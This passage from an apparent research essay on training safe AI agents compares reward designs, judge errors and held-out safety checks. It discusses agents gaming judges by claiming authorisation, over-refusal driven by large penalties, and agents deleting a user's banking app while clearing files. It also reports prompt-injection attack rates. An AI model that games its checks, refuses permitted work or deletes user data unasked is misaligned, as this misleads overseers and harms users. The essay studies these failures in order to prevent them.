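| Ordinary task with hostile instructions hidden in the environment | 0.25*US* + 0.25*S* + 0.5*U* |

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent in the last situation earns 1 for finishing the task safely, 0.5 for finishing it but also obeying the hidden instructions, and 0.25 for staying safe without finishing. The formula discourages needless refusal, but it does so by rewarding an agent more for finishing the task and causing harm than for staying safe without finishing.

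*Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents a method called MOSAIC, in which the agent plans, writes out a safety check if it chooses to, and then acts or refuses. A language model compares each pair among four attempts at the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so an attempt can collect up to 3. The full reward is

*R* = points from comparisons + format score − length penalty

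The format score is at most 2, and the length penalty starts at 400 tokens per turn. Comparing attempts helps the judge distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that stops after doing part of the damage. The trained Qwen2.5 model refused 87% of harmful tasks when the judge compared attempts, but 79% when it scored them one at a time. However, the points only rank the four attempts, so the least bad one can still earn 3 points when all four are harmful.

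MOSAIC's effects depended on how each model had behaved before training:

| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

The last column comes from a different benchmark, so Qwen3 could refuse more harmless tasks on one benchmark and complete more on the other. Phi-4 refused too much before training, and training made it more useful but slightly more harmful. Its vulnerability to hostile instructions in the user's prompt also rose, from 19% to 28%.

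Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in several ways. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better only in the three middle columns.

| Training | Harm score | Harmless tasks, AgentHarm | Harmless tasks, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 49.4 | 90.4 |
| Imitation, ordinary tasks only | 45.6 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 85.2 |
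| Imitation, with safety examples | 20.3 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 19.4 | 65.0 |
| Imitation with safety examples, then reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 84.2 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 46.8 |

The second row serves as a control. Imitating ordinary tool use alone halved the success rate on AgentDojo, so the safety examples do not explain that loss. On AgentDyn, adding the safety examples coincided with a further fall, from 25.0% to 6.1%. Liu and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train an agent on usefulness alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 49.4% to 19.4% comes from the safety reward. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation restored some usefulness, but successful attacks nearly doubled.

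Loye and colleagues' reward cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9, but its function-calling accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With a simpler reward modelled on Sha and colleagues', the risk score fell to 24.2 and accuracy to 80.8%. The two rewards' risk scores were much closer on Qwen3-14B, at 24.8 and 26.4. Direct preference optimisation gave that model its lowest risk score, 11.8, but cut its function-calling accuracy to 0.2%.

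Loye and colleagues do not report how often their agent refuses harmless requests, and one of their examples shows why the figure would help. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained with three of the four other methods deleted two apps, including a banking app. The agent trained on rubrics asked which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues credit it with detecting the risk of data loss, but it did not mention that risk in its written reasoning. It asked because it believed that no tool reported app sizes, although the other agents had got them from the search tool.

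None of the three projects tested what happens to a kind of harm when the reward leaves it out. Loye and colleagues ran the closest test, dropping one group of criteria at a time. Without the criteria for the final response, the overall safety score fell from 84.1 to 72.1, and without those for choosing tools it fell to 78.4. Both scores are well above the untrained model's 47.3. Without the criteria for tool arguments, the score rose to 90.3, but the agent became less accurate at calling functions. These scores combine many kinds of harm, so we can't tell from them whether the harms covered by the dropped criteria became more common.

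MOSAIC also reduced privacy leaks on a benchmark outside its training data, from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4, but Phi-4's helpfulness score dropped from 0.87 to 0.76. The judge could have penalised leaks during training, so this is evidence that models keep avoiding a scored harm in new situations, not that they also avoid harms the judge didn't score.

A judge can catch harms that nobody listed, including harms that depend on meaning, but the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's actions the same and varied only how the task described them. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harmful attempts when the task asked for a confirmation of compliance, but only 1 of 6 when the task also stated that the action was authorised. The state judge, which never reads the trajectory, caught all 6 both times. The samples are too small to show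 how large the effect is, but if it is real, an agent in training might earn reward by claiming in its own messages that it had permission.

### What a false alarm does to safe work

An attempt can be counted as harmful if either the state judge or the trajectory judge flags it. This catches more harm, but on OS-Harm it increased false alarms from 6 to 15 out of 86 harmless attempts. Liu and colleagues' judge may raise false alarms more often. The precision and recall of its 4-billion-parameter version imply that it flags about 35% of the safe attempts in ATBench, a benchmark they helped develop.

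Suppose we replace the office agent's address checker with a combined verdict and keep the penalty at 2. The new check catches the outside email and the public link, but it also wrongly flags a search for the finance team's addresses as snooping on personal data.

| Attempt | Flagged? | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the report to the team | No | 1 | +1.5 |
| Looks up the team's addresses, then emails the report | Yes, wrongly | −1 | −0.5 |
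| Emails the team and copies in an outside address | Yes | −1 | −0.5 |
| Opens the folder to anyone on the internet and emails the team a link | Yes | −1 | −0.5 |

Training now discourages the careful attempt as strongly as it discourages the public link. If the judge keeps making this mistake, the agent will stop checking who is on the team, even though checking could prevent both kinds of disclosure.

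As training makes harm rarer, a larger share of penalties falls on safe work. If 5% of attempts do harm, a judge with OS-Harm's error rates correctly flags about 3.9% of all attempts and wrongly flags 16.6%, so about four out of five penalties fall on safe work.

Large penalties can also make refusal the best policy. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of λ, a safe delivery earns 1 − (15/86)λ on average. Refusing earns 0, assuming the judges never flag a refusal, so refusing earns more once λ exceeds about 5.7. If the judges flag a particular safe habit 60% of the time, a penalty of 2 already makes refusing better than using that habit.

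Developers could penalise an attempt only when both judges flag it. On OS-Harm this would cut false alarms to 5 of 86, but it would also reduce the number of harms caught from 47 to 33 of the 61. Setia and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. The judges disagreed on about 16% of attempts, which is manageable for a one-off search, but in a training run the size of Loye and colleagues', human reviewers would have to check about 9,000 attempts.

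### Checks kept out of the reward

None of these additions tells developers whether an agent has learned to avoid harm or only to avoid whatever the reward penalises. Held-out checks can, if developers choose them before training. For the office agent, they might divide the checks like this:

| Harm | Checks in the reward | Held-out checks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the report | Outside email | Public link |
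| Losing old reports | Deletion | Overwriting |
| Disrupting colleagues' calendars | None | Cancelled meetings, moved meetings |

The test would then run as follows:

1. Train several agents with the checks in the reward, and the same number of controls without the safety reward.
2. At fixed points during training, run every agent on the same new tasks. Include some that it can finish safely and some where a harmful shortcut is tempting.
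3. Score all the attempts with an oracle that covers both columns of checks and shares neither code nor a judge with the reward. Record refusals and task success as well.
4. Compare each harm's rate with the control's, first across all attempts and then only among attempts in which no check in the reward would have fired. The second comparison allows for rescaling.
5. Repeat with a different division of the checks, so that the result does not depend on one choice of what to leave out.

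More public links than in the control runs would point to a route change, and more cancelled meetings would point to displacement. If both become rarer while the agent finishes as many tasks as before, its avoidance has spread. Setia and colleagues' independent oracle is a good example to follow for step 3. A second language-model judge would be a poor substitute, because Wong and colleagues found that judges outside the reward shared most of the blind spots that their model learned to exploit.

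The training would take a modest amount of computing. One of Loye and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs. Developers could leave out each of the three harms in turn and add a control. With five runs of each, that would be 20 runs, or about 70 hours on the same machine. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the rate of one harm, they would need roughly 700 attempts per condition, and more if the runs differ widely. Building a realistic office and a reliable oracle would probably cost more than the training.

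After the test, developers may want to add the held-out checks to the reward. If they add them all, an agent that has learned to avoid only the few events being checked will pass every check, just like an agent that has learned to avoid harm in general. Developers will have no check left to tell the two apart, and will discover the narrow learning only when the agent does something harmful that nobody listed.

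Held-out checks can also lose their value more gradually. If developers keep whichever version of an agent does best on these checks, they select for passing them even though the reward never includes them. Liu and colleagues saved their model every 50 steps and reported results for the best version. If they chose that version using the same benchmarks, the results somewhat overstate how well the model performs. Deciding in advance when to stop training avoids this.

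When developers hold a check out of the reward, training does nothing directly about the harm it measures. For a very serious harm, they can put their broadest check in the reward and hold out a check for one unusual route to that harm. They can also use held-out checks to block actions once the agent is in service. Blocking actions during training would defeat the purpose of holding the checks out, because a blocked action can make the agent fail its task, and the lost reward would teach it to avoid that action. When a held-out check reveals a problem that the reward has to cover, developers need a new held-out check to replace it, and they can look for one by searching with the state judge again.
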